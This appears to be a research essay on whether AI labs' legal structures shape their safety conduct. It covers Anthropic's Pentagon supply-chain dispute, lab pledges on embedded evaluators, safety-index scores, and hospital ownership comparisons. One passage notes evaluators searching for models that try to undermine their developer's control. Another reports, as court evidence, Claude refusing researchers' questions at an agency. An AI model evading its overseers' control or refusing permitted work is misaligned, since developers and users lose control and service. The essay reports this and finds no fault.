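In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow any lawful use. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Talks failed in late February. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and on 3 March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. This label lets the Pentagon keep a supplier's products out of its contracts.

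xAI had already agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Trump's order, and Sam Altman later admitted that the timing looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Google signed a classified agreement that spring.

OpenAI's and Google's agreements both mention the two dangers that worried Anthropic. OpenAI allowed "all lawful purposes" but said the military could not use its models for domestic mass surveillance, or to direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*, drawing on the BBC, reports that Google's contract allows "any lawful government purpose" and restricts mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind in October, told the BBC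 that Google seemed to have no right to veto the Pentagon's uses and little knowledge of them.

The labs therefore disagreed less about which uses were dangerous than about who should decide. Anthropic wanted a limit that would hold even if the law allowed the use, while OpenAI and Google accepted limits that depend largely on the government's rules and judgement.

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, winning one case and losing the other. On 27 August, a federal judge in San Francisco permanently blocked the designation made under a law about sabotage by an adversary. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

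On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority did not require hostile intent because that law covers manipulation of a product by "any person". The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, concluding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought that this law required malicious intent too.

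The upheld designation remains in force, so Pentagon contracting officers can order contractors to remove Claude from work for the department. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018.

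The contract was small for Anthropic, but refusing put more at risk, because the designation threatened its sales to every company that works for the Pentagon. Mission control does not explain the refusal well, because OpenAI is also mission-controlled and it signed. Anthropic's trust also had not yet appointed a majority of the board, and no public record shows what the trustees advised.

### Who would slow down, and on what conditions?

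On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow AI progress. The first step in his plan was to admit embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a lab with access close to an employee's. Altman promised the same at OpenAI. The table compares what the labs offered with what they had done by the end of November. The shared condition in the second column comes from the Future of Life Institute's July report.

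| Lab | Condition for slowing down | Position on embedded evaluators | Carried out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Other leading labs stop too, and outsiders can verify it; in November it delayed some work alone | Promised employee-like access | Six METR staff admitted; work begun with Accenture and SecureBio |
| OpenAI | Other leading labs stop too, and outsiders can verify it | Promised "employee-like access" | Limited pilots with four organisations |
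| Google DeepMind | The same, according to Demis Hassabis, then its chief executive | Hassabis supported the idea | No embedded team announced |
| Meta | No offer to slow down | None beyond the White House accord | No embedded team announced |
| xAI | No offer to slow down | Elon Musk supported the idea | No embedded team announced |

In July, two mission-controlled labs and a subsidiary of a listed company attached the same condition, a condition one would expect from competitors.

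Google's position now looks less certain. Hassabis spoke in favour of evaluators after handing leadership of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu in August. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) quotes Kavukcuoglu as saying on 30 November that "being at the frontier is priority zero", though he also promised to keep humans in charge of AI systems that improve themselves.

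Amodei moved in the other direction. On the day Anthropic listed its shares, he said the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident in the safety of its systems, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Eleven days later he announced delays that did not depend on other labs.

### The White House accord

The leaders of all five labs, mostly chief executives of the lab or its parent, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Nvidia's chief executive also signed, but Microsoft's attended without signing. The signatories agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls on their models, a team that checks whether they work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.

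Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." No court can enforce the accord. It doesn't create a common auditor or specify how to test a model, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

The four layers are the same for every signatory, but legal form could still affect how well they work. Mark Zuckerberg could replace the members of Meta's board committee if he disliked its conclusions, but Sam Altman could not do this at OpenAI. If all five labs set up an independent committee, a researcher who only counted committees would miss this difference.

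### Which promises have the labs carried out?

Anthropic has done the most to open itself to outside evaluators. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. The team's six members have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. They cannot see some material, such as customer data and the design of the models. Anthropic can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, but it cannot veto METR's conclusions. METR may say publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive.

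Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, Accenture, was less convincing. Anthropic announced the arrangement in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) on 18 September, the same day that evaluators and researchers published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). One of the letter's conditions is that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the lab. But Accenture and Anthropic had been running a joint business group since December 2025 (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*), and Anthropic pays for the evaluation.

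On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for short pilots on specific subjects. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests for six weeks.

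These pilots fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

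OpenAI said the programme supported its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme plausibly meets those commitments but not Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. The accord may have given OpenAI an easier standard than the one it had set for itself.

As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions with evaluators, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. Anthropic then gave METR freer terms but kept the right to approve reports by firms new to the work.

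Google tried a different kind of outside test before the September promises. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes using cryptographically secure environments to make test results for private models more trustworthy. Such a test could measure how a model performs, but not whether managers ignored a warning about it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. These four labs have quite different owners, but all gave METR access to their most capable internal models half a year before the accord.

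### Why would the labs grow alike?

If competition is the cause, labs should relax a restriction when a rival gains from not having it, and a lab with a large lead should relax it last. OpenAI's quick agreement with the Pentagon fits this prediction, since it took over business that Anthropic had just lost. Competition explains the use of embedded evaluators less well. A lab saves time and protects its secrets by keeping evaluators out, so a race for customers would normally lead labs to avoid them.

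Shared staff and ideas could better explain the labs' use of evaluators. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) discusses an "insular development ecosystem" behind the leading models. METR now works inside both labs and could carry methods from one to the other, much as DiMaggio and Powell thought consultants did. If this explanation is right, a practice should spread with the people who know it, even to labs whose customers and regulators never asked for it. But employees who share ideas may not be able to change company policy. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits on military use, and both companies made deals with the Pentagon anyway.

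If common legal duties make labs act alike, changes should come soon after a law takes effect, often use the law's own words, and appear mostly in the places it covers. Safety frameworks fit this pattern, but no law required embedded evaluators. California sued OpenAI over its safety record in the week the company announced its four assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI had probably negotiated the agreements before then, because Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is dated 13 November.

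Common customers or investors best explain the military contracts. DiMaggio and Powell predicted that organisations would grow more alike the more their field dealt with the state or depended on a single source of money. The Pentagon paid several labs and asked them all for the same clause, which allowed all lawful uses. After Anthropic's designation, the other labs also knew what might happen if they refused. Mistral works for the French armed forces, so the general move into defence does not depend on the Pentagon, although the demand for all lawful uses does. Shared investors seem to matter less here, since Google owns part of Anthropic and accepted terms that Anthropic had refused.

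### Could legal form still matter?

Labs can behave alike even if legal form has a large effect, because other labs may copy a restrained one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trust leads one lab to admit ten evaluators, and a rival with a conventional legal form admits eight because it worries about looking careless. If neither would have admitted any without the trust, the trust added ten evaluators at the first lab and eight at the second. But someone who compared the two labs would conclude that it had added only two.

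The method fails in this example because the second lab no longer shows what the first would have done without a trust. Something similar may have happened in September 2026, when Altman made his promise after Amodei's. However, nobody has shown that Anthropic's trust led to Amodei's plan, and the recent break-ins gave both men reason to act. Rivals can also influence Anthropic, which gave their progress as a reason for dropping its pause pledge.

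Legal form might also matter only in rare decisions that require a lab to give up a great deal. Most of the time, a board has no reason to overrule managers who are doing what every other lab does. In 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all had Pentagon contracts with the same ceiling, and a researcher who stopped there might have concluded that their structures made no difference. A few months later, the Pentagon demanded a clause that Anthropic alone refused to accept. But the other mission-controlled lab was among those that signed.

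## Could founders' beliefs, money or chance explain the differences?

Panels of experts have graded AI companies on safety four times since December 2024, and Anthropic has come first every time. In the latest edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies. On a scale where 4.0 is an A and 2.0 a C, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32 and xAI 0.65. The two mission-controlled labs took the top two places, which fits the idea that mission control makes labs more careful. But the ranking could also be due to founders who worried more about AI, to who funded the labs, or to luck.

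The institute's staff collected evidence from company documents, press reports, benchmark results and a survey, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. The areas are risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Reviewers gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best and chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute turned the letters into numbers, averaged them within each area, and averaged the six areas. It admits it can't verify what companies say and has trouble telling a secretive company from a careless one.

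| Lab | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | July 2026 without governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | 2.46 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | 2.12 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | 2.00 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

The last column averages the published letter grades for the other five areas. The editions used 33 to 42 indicators and six to eight reviewers, so small changes between editions mean little.

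Some differences between labs don't fit an explanation based on legal form. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* ranked Google DeepMind above OpenAI, although OpenAI's nonprofit had full control of the company at the time. OpenAI had refused to take part in the survey, and the institute lowered the transparency grade of companies that didn't engage with it. But even a penalty of a whole letter grade would have lowered OpenAI's overall score by only 0.17 points, less than the 0.23-point gap between the two companies.

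OpenAI moved ahead in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), three months before its restructuring. The institute's reasons included OpenAI's published whistleblowing policy, its fuller account of outside tests and its thorough answers to the institute's survey. OpenAI's managers had done all of this under the old legal form.

Meta's score doubled between 2024 and 2026, although Mark Zuckerberg controlled the company throughout. Meta and xAI also swapped places in the latest edition, which may partly reflect which companies answered the survey. Meta was the only American company that had not responded in December 2025, according to *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025). In 2026, Meta responded and xAI did not.

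### Does the index give marks for legal form?

One of the four indicators in the index's governance area is company structure. The institute defines this as whether a company's legal setup includes enforceable commitments to put safety before profit, and its examples are public benefit status and capped equity. OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore earn marks for their legal form itself, which makes the index partly circular, like SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks.

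The reviewers' comments in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) confirm that they consider legal form, since they judged a public benefit corporation better than a pure for-profit company. But they haven't always given much credit for the label. In December 2024 the institute described xAI as a public benefit corporation, although xAI had dropped that status seven months earlier, and the reviewers still failed it on governance.

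Without the governance grades, the 2026 averages are 2.46 for Anthropic, 2.12 for OpenAI and 2.00 for Google DeepMind. The order stays the same, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind nearly tie. OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is 0.27 in the official totals, 0.15 in the average of all six letter grades, and 0.12 when that average leaves out governance. Most of the narrowing therefore comes from rounding, because letter grades are coarser than the original scores. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI falls from 0.45 to 0.34 without governance.

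The 2024 edition gave exact scores for each area, which avoids the rounding problem. Without governance, Anthropic would have scored 2.07, Google DeepMind 1.53 and OpenAI 1.30, in the same order. The same calculation with the Future of Life Institute's letter grades from December 2025 gives 2.46 for Anthropic, 2.20 for OpenAI and 1.92 for Google DeepMind. The marks given directly for structure therefore explain only a little of the ranking.

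Reviewers also knew which company they were grading, so someone who admires Anthropic's trust might read its safety framework more generously. This circularity is less direct and harder to remove. The institute could test for it by hiding the companies' names from some reviewers, though an expert would probably recognise most of the documents.

### How likely is this ranking by chance?

If the ranking were random, OpenAI and Anthropic would take the top two places one time in 36, because nine companies can form 36 equally likely pairs. But four of the nine are Chinese or French companies that have published no safety framework, so ranking above them is not much of an achievement. Among the five American labs (counting Google DeepMind as American because of its parent), the chance rises to one in ten.

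Researchers often ask for a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. No ranking of these five labs could meet that standard, because even if the two mission-controlled labs took the top two places, chance alone would produce that result 10% of the time.

The one-in-ten figure assumes that somebody chose the pair before seeing the ranking. If Anthropic and Google DeepMind had come top, a commentator could have pointed out that Google had put money into both. Elon Musk helped to found both OpenAI and xAI, and founders control both Meta and xAI. Including the original pair, that makes four pairs that could have seemed meaningful, and a random order would put one of them on top 40% of the time. That figure is probably too high, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's founders were arguing for unusual structures well before the index existed, but one in ten is too low if the groups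 were defined after reading the scores.

The four editions are also not independent tests, so multiplying their probabilities together would be wrong. Stuart Russell, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and David Krueger each served on at least three of the panels, and most company policies carried over from one edition to the next.

Disagreement among the reviewers adds more uncertainty. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error. If all seven reviewers had graded every area and one had marked OpenAI a full letter lower throughout, OpenAI's score would have fallen by 0.14, about half of its lead over Google DeepMind. The same change would matter much less to Anthropic, which leads Google DeepMind by 0.65.

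### Founders' beliefs

Anthropic's founders chose its legal form because of beliefs about AI that would probably have made the lab cautious anyway, so comparisons make mission control look more effective than it is. TIME reports that in 2021 they ignored venture capitalists' usual advice to innovate on the product but not on the company's structure. Anthropic's executives later picked the first five trustees.

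OpenAI and Anthropic also share some of these beliefs because some of the same people shaped both labs. Dario Amodei wrote most of OpenAI's charter before he left to start Anthropic. Both labs may therefore rank at the top of the index because of a small group of colleagues who worked together before 2021, and counting them as two separate successes for mission control would be a mistake.

Even experts find it hard to separate founders' beliefs from a lab's structure. The Future of Life Institute's 2024 reviewers, for example, praised both Anthropic's founders and its structure when they commended the "considerable care" the founders had put into its governance.

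xAI helps to separate them a little. Musk has warned about the dangers of AI for more than a decade, and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In the 2024 index, xAI had the highest score of six companies for transparency and communication, partly because of his support for SB 1047. It scored zero for risk assessment, because it had published no substantial tests of its models. Musk's beliefs seem to have influenced what he told the public much more than what xAI did before a release.

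Musk's worries may be less sincere than Amodei's. But if we judge sincerity only by how a founder's lab behaves, founders' beliefs can explain any result. A fairer test would use what founders said and did before they had a company to defend. By that standard Musk looks rather worried, so stated beliefs alone don't appear to be enough to explain the differences.

Even sincere founders face competition. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Kulp that companies have an incentive to rush out products before their rivals "even if they have the best intentions".

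### Investors and advertising money

Anthropic's early investors included people who were already worried about AI. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as one of them. Such investors are more willing to accept a trust, and they may put less pressure on a lab to release models quickly. If so, they partly explain Anthropic's conduct, and comparisons that ignore them overstate the effect of legal form.

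Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, an awkward connection because the institute's index always ranks Anthropic first. However, the reviewers are independent of him, and Musk's lab has the lowest score of the five American labs even though Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015.

Studying a lab whose investors changed would help separate this influence from that of legal form. Anthropic is a weak example. Sam Bankman-Fried, who also funded AI safety research, invested about $500 million in the company in 2022. After his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed, its bankruptcy estate sold the shares to other investors in 2024. Anthropic's conduct did not obviously change afterwards, but the shares carried no votes, so the new owners had little formal power to change it.

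Anthropic's later investors probably push in the other direction. In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic, $10 billion of it immediately and the rest if the company met certain milestones, according to Nolan (2026). Microsoft had committed $5 billion and Nvidia $10 billion in late 2025. Investors on this scale want Anthropic to grow, and milestones could give its managers a reason to hurry. That pressure would hide some of the restraint a trust provides, so a comparison could understate the trust's effect.

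Google funds Anthropic but controls DeepMind, which allows a rough comparison. If Google's money alone determined how labs behave, the two should look more alike than they do. The 0.65-point gap between them could come from Google's control of DeepMind, which is an effect of legal form, or from Anthropic's founders.

Alphabet and Meta can also fund AI research from their advertising businesses, without raising money from investors. This could make them more patient, as when Google kept its chatbots private until after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI and Anthropic need outside capital, so they have more reason to show progress. If so, a comparison that ignores funding is unfair to mission control, because the mission-controlled labs are under more commercial pressure.

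Google and Meta are both large listed companies with supervoting stock and enormous advertising income, yet Google DeepMind scored 0.69 points higher than Meta. That gap is slightly larger than the one between Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Companies that share a conventional legal form and plentiful advertising money can evidently still behave very differently.

### Customers, capability and country

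Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and IBM's high transparency score suggests that business customers reward openness. Such customers therefore tend to make Anthropic look better independently of its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The size of a lab's consumer base also affects the index through its current-harms grades. Reviewers cited lawsuits that blame products connected with OpenAI and Google for users' deaths, and hundreds of millions of people use those companies' chatbots. A lab with fewer consumers has fewer chances to cause this kind of harm. Anthropic got a B- for current harms and OpenAI got a C, a difference that accounts for about a quarter of the gap between their letter grades.

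A mission-controlled lab can do fairly well even with a huge consumer business, as OpenAI did. Selling to businesses and governments is not enough for a lab to do well, since Mistral does this and came last of the nine.

A lab with the best models could score higher because it has more dangerous abilities to test for, more money for safety researchers, and more attention from journalists and governments. The mission-controlled labs have often been at or near the frontier, so this bias also makes mission control look better than it is. Capability can lower a lab's score too, because a more capable model gives the lab more ways to fail.

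In 2024 capability predicted the safety ranking better than legal form did. The index listed scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one:

| Company | Chatbot Arena score | Arena rank | Safety rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1300 | 1 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 1284 | 2 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 1266 | 3 | 2 |
| Meta | 1252 | 4 | 6 |
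| xAI | 1248 | 5 | 5 |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | 1234 | 6 | 4 |

The three companies with the most popular models also had the three highest safety scores. If the six companies were ranked at random, this would happen one time in 20, though the warning about choosing groups after seeing the results applies here too. Capability does not explain the order within the top three, because OpenAI had the best model of the three but the lowest safety score. The institute considered giving an extra third of a point to companies with much smaller staffs or weaker models, but dropped the idea. The change would not have affected the ranking.

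Google DeepMind is the best case for separating capability from legal form, because it competes directly with OpenAI and Anthropic but has no mission body above it. It scores below both, but only slightly below OpenAI. This is some evidence that much of the gap between the leading labs and the rest comes from capability or resources rather than control by a mission body.

A company's country matters mainly when the comparison includes all nine companies. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute warned that its index rewards self-governance and information-sharing, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. It also noted that Chinese companies already had to follow AI regulations. Both mission-controlled labs are American, so including Chinese companies with low scores makes mission control look better.

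Comparing only the American labs removes most of this problem. Foreign companies don't always score lower. In 2024, Zhipu ranked above xAI and Meta. Mistral's last place in 2026 shows that strict regulation at home does not guarantee a high score, although many of the EU's rules on frontier models were still new.

### Companies that break the usual pattern

At Anthropic, worried founders and mission control go together. Companies that have one without the other, or neither, are therefore especially useful.

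| Company | Founders' public view of extreme risks | Legal form | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xAI | Musk has long called AI dangerous | Benefit corporation in 2023–24, ordinary company since | Lowest American score in 2026 |
| Mistral | Leaders play the risks down | Ordinary French company | Lowest of all nine scores |
| Inflection AI | Mustafa Suleyman wrote a book about containing the risks | Public benefit corporation without a mission body | Two of the three founders and most staff moved to Microsoft in 2024 |
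| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever says safety is its whole purpose | No trust or nonprofit announced | Not in the index |

Mistral can't separate beliefs from form, because it has neither worried leaders nor a mission body. Both explanations predict its low score.

Inflection is a more informative case. Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started the company in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman. It raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia. Nine months later Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the staff joined Microsoft, which reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a licence to its models. Inflection remained in business but stopped competing to build the most advanced models.

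Inflection kept its legal form, but two of its three founders left for Microsoft, taking their beliefs and skills with them. A trust could not have forced them to stay. OpenAI came close to the same outcome in November 2023, when most of its employees threatened to leave for Microsoft.

Safe Superintelligence could become the best test of how much founders' beliefs matter. Sutskever started it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, and by April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion without selling a product. Meta reportedly tried to buy the company that year. Sutskever refused, and Meta hired Gross instead. If Sutskever refused because of the company's purpose, then a determined founder turned down a buyer without a trust or foundation to back him.

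So far the company has faced few of the choices that test a frontier lab. For example, it has no customers to lose by delaying a release. Comparing it with other labs will be useful once it has a powerful model that investors want it to sell and a rival is already selling a similar one. If it then behaved as cautiously as Anthropic, founders' beliefs would look more important than mission control.

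### Why would a company choose its own restraints?

Economists have the same problem with ordinary companies, whose owners and managers choose much of their own governance. In *The Structure of Corporate Ownership* (1985), Harold Demsetz and Kenneth Lehn studied 511 large American companies and found no significant relationship between a company's profitability and how much of its stock a few large shareholders held.

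Demsetz and Lehn argued that owners choose the arrangement that suits their company, not that ownership is unimportant. For example, large shareholders were more common where profits were unstable, because managers there need closer supervision. If those shareholders help the company perform as well as its rivals, a comparison shows no difference, even though removing them would harm it.

If Anthropic's founders created the trust to offset strong pressure they expected from investors, the lab might be about as careful as Google DeepMind, which has no such investors. An observer would then wrongly conclude that the trust had done nothing.

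It is easy to credit a lab's legal structure with caution that comes from its founders' beliefs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that worried founders add 4 points to a lab's caution and a trust adds 1, and that only worried founders create trusts. A lab with both will be 5 points more cautious than a lab with neither. Crediting the whole difference to the trust would make its effect look five times as large as it is.

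Demsetz and Lehn also found more concentrated ownership in sports and media companies, where owners may value influence as well as profit. Frontier AI probably offers owners similar influence. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, without special votes the founders' combined stake would have given them only a limited voice among public shareholders. The founders arranged for such votes through the Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general votes, according to Anthropic's registration statement.

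In Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach's model, from *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998), a chief executive who performs well becomes harder to replace and can bargain for less independent directors. The board's independence is then partly a result of the company's success, and a researcher who treats it only as a cause will misread the relationship.

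OpenAI in 2023 fits this model fairly well, since ChatGPT had succeeded under Sam Altman's leadership and he outlasted most of the directors who dismissed him. Anthropic fits only partly. Its founders arranged to receive a majority of the general votes once the company had become very valuable, but they left the trust the right to elect most of the board.

Self-selection also limits what other labs can learn from Anthropic. Its managers helped design the trust and mostly share its aims. If a law forced Meta to accept a similar trust, Zuckerberg might resist it, withhold information or appeal to employees. That trust might restrain Meta more than Anthropic's restrains Anthropic, because there would be more disagreement, or it might fail completely.

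### What happens after the founders leave?

Defenders of mission control can accept nearly all of this and still think that legal form matters, because founders retire, sell their companies or change their minds. A trust that outlives them can choose directors who hold the founders' original beliefs, and those directors can appoint a chief executive who shares those beliefs.

In the invented example, suppose that the founders leave and ordinary successors care only about profit. A lab without a trust would lose all 4 points of caution from its founders. A trust that chose successors who shared the founders' views might save 3 of those points and still add 1 of its own. The trust would then account for 4 points, compared with 1 while the founders were in charge. A study of only the founders' years would miss most of the trust's value.

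No mission-controlled lab has yet operated without a founder in charge. When Anthropic filed its registration statement in October 2026, Dario Amodei was still its chief executive and Daniela Amodei its president. OpenAI has lost most of its founders, but Altman outlasted the board that dismissed him and remains chief executive, and the present Foundation directors owe their places partly to that dispute.

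A comparison could begin with Google DeepMind, whose co-founder Demis Hassabis handed over its leadership in August 2026. No trust or foundation had a say in choosing his successor. If Google DeepMind becomes less cautious over the next few years while Anthropic stays the same after a similar change of leadership, that would support the argument for mission control. The two departures would have to be reasonably close together, because both labs' competitors and models will also change over time.

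Preserving beliefs can also do harm if the beliefs are wrong or out of date. Trustees who held to the founders' 2021 views might ignore evidence that one danger was exaggerated or that a new one was more urgent. Anthropic's trustees would need to preserve its purpose while changing their minds about how to pursue it.

OpenAI's structure may not last long enough to be tested. One person interviewed by Fortune said that if the structure made it hard to list shares at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify their October 2025 agreement. Altman would then have helped change the rules meant to bind his successors.

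## What do industries with many more firms show?

The United States has thousands of hospitals, owned by nonprofits, investors or governments. Researchers can compare hundreds of them doing the same work under different owners, which nobody can do with five AI labs. They can also study nursing homes and foundation-owned Danish companies. Founders and owners in these industries often chose their legal form, as Anthropic's founders did, so the most useful studies examine an outside change that affected every kind of owner at once.

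### One incentive, three kinds of hospital

*Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (Duggan, 2000) uses such a change in California. In 1990 the state began to pay hospitals extra if at least 25% of their costs came from uninsured patients and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. The amount depended on the number of days that Medicaid patients spent in the hospital. A typical hospital just below the threshold could gain about $3 million a year by attracting a few more poor patients.

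Duggan followed 397 hospitals from 1987 to 1995. Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals both pursued the newly profitable Medicaid patients and kept avoiding the uninsured, with no significant difference between them. Public hospitals did not respond to the change in profitability. Their share of the state's Medicaid patients fell from more than 42% to 29% within five years, while their share of uninsured patients rose from 38% to 48%.

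He also found that for every $100 of extra payments, net worth rose by $85 at nonprofit hospitals and by $100 at for-profit ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Both kinds mostly bought financial assets and did not spend the money on better care for the poor. Public hospitals gained nothing, because local governments cut their subsidies by as much as the new programme paid.

The law forbids nonprofits from distributing profits to the people who control them, but this made no visible difference to how these hospitals pursued money. That gives some reason to doubt that OpenAI's old profit cap would make its managers less commercial. But Duggan points out that nonprofit hospitals receive fewer donations and less volunteer labour than most nonprofits, so they may be unusually businesslike. Admitting profitable patients was also legal.

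### Where outsiders cannot easily check

Billing gives hospitals more opportunity to cheat. *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?* (Silverman and Skinner, 2001) studied upcoding, the practice of recording a diagnosis that pays more than the correct one. Pneumonia is hard to tell apart from certain other respiratory infections, but Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, paid about $2,000 more for those other infections. Between 1989 and 1996, the share of these patients with the most expensive diagnosis rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that stayed nonprofit, 23 at those that stayed for-profit, and 37 at those that converted to for-profit.

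Ownership therefore mattered more for doubtful billing than for openly seeking Medicaid patients. Nonprofit managers may have cared more about their reputation, or felt less pressure to raise profits. But nonprofits did some doubtful billing too, since sicker patients alone can't easily explain an increase of 10 points.

Differences in the quality of care are much smaller. In a meta-analysis for the *Canadian Medical Association Journal*, P. J. Devereaux and colleagues (2002) pooled 15 studies covering more than 26,000 hospitals and 38 million patients, and found that the risk of death was about 2% higher at for-profit hospitals than at nonprofit ones. *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction*, which uses newer data on heart attacks, reports a lower death rate at for-profits during the first stay (6.26%, compared with 6.53% at nonprofits)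 but a higher likelihood of readmission within 30 days. Gaps this small could come from differences between the hospitals' patients.

Hospitals with different legal forms differ more in which services they offer. *Does Corporate Ownership Matter?* (Horwitz 2005) compared more than 30 services at urban hospitals. For-profits were the most likely to offer profitable services, and government hospitals were the most likely to offer unprofitable ones, such as emergency psychiatric care. Nonprofits were often in between. Managers can decide against opening a department more easily, and less visibly, than they can turn away a poor patient who needs it.

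Nursing homes are harder for customers to judge, because many residents are too ill or confused to complain. Vikram Comondore and colleagues (2009) reviewed 82 studies for the *BMJ*. All statistically significant differences favoured nonprofit homes in 40 studies and for-profit homes in three. Nonprofits had about 11% more or better-qualified staff, and their residents had lower odds of pressure sores.

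*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) shows that conduct can also change when the legal form stays the same. The study covered about 12,400 for-profit nursing homes between 2000 and 2017. Private equity firms, which usually buy companies partly with borrowed money and hope to sell them at a profit within a few years, bought 1,674 of these homes. The data covered 4.2 million short-stay Medicare patients.

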